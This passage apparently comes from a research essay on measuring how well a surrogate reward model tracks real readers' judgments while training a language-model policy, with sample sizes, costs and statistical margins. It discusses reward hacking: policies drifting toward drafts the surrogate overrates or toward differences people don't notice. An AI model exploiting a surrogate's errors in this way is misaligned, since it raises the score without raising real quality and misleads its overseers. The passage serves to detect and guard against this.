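The most useful measure of a surrogate's accuracy is its agreement with real readers on several drafts that the current policy wrote for the same question. Results on older text or text from other sources can be badly misleading. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained only on other texts was the best of the five at ranking such texts and the worst at ranking the policy's. The score of Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on answers by models it hadn't learned from. With 400 drafts, a developer could estimate a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.06. One reading of each draft would cost $340 at Band and colleagues' rate of $0.85 per reading. Having two people read some of the drafts would show how much of the disagreement between the surrogate and readers comes from variation between readers.

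Developers should measure the error separately for the highest-scoring drafts, because training makes drafts like these more common. A random sample will contain few of them, so developers need to generate many drafts and send the top-scoring 1% to readers. A gap between score and quality is normal among these drafts, even in the harmless model at the start of this section, because choosing high scores also picks out drafts that the surrogate happened to overrate. Developers should worry if real quality stops rising as the score rises, which happens when errors are concentrated on middling texts.

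Anyone training on a surrogate should also check whether its scores for drafts answering the same question differ by about as much as people's forecasts do. If people's forecasts vary much more between drafts, the surrogate is missing information that training could use. If the surrogate's scores vary much more, training may reward differences that people don't notice.

A small human test, repeated during training, can catch problems that the other measurements miss. Developers could save five copies of the policy over a run and have people read each copy's paragraphs on the same 200 questions, with new readers each time so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. At $0.85 each, the 1,000 readings would cost $850. If the difference in readers' logarithmic scores between two copies has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, the average difference would have a 95% margin of error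 of about 0.07, small enough to detect a loss slightly larger than the one from misreading "fairly confident" in the earlier example. If people's scores stall while the surrogate's keep rising, developers can go back to an earlier copy and add the new readings to the surrogate's training data.
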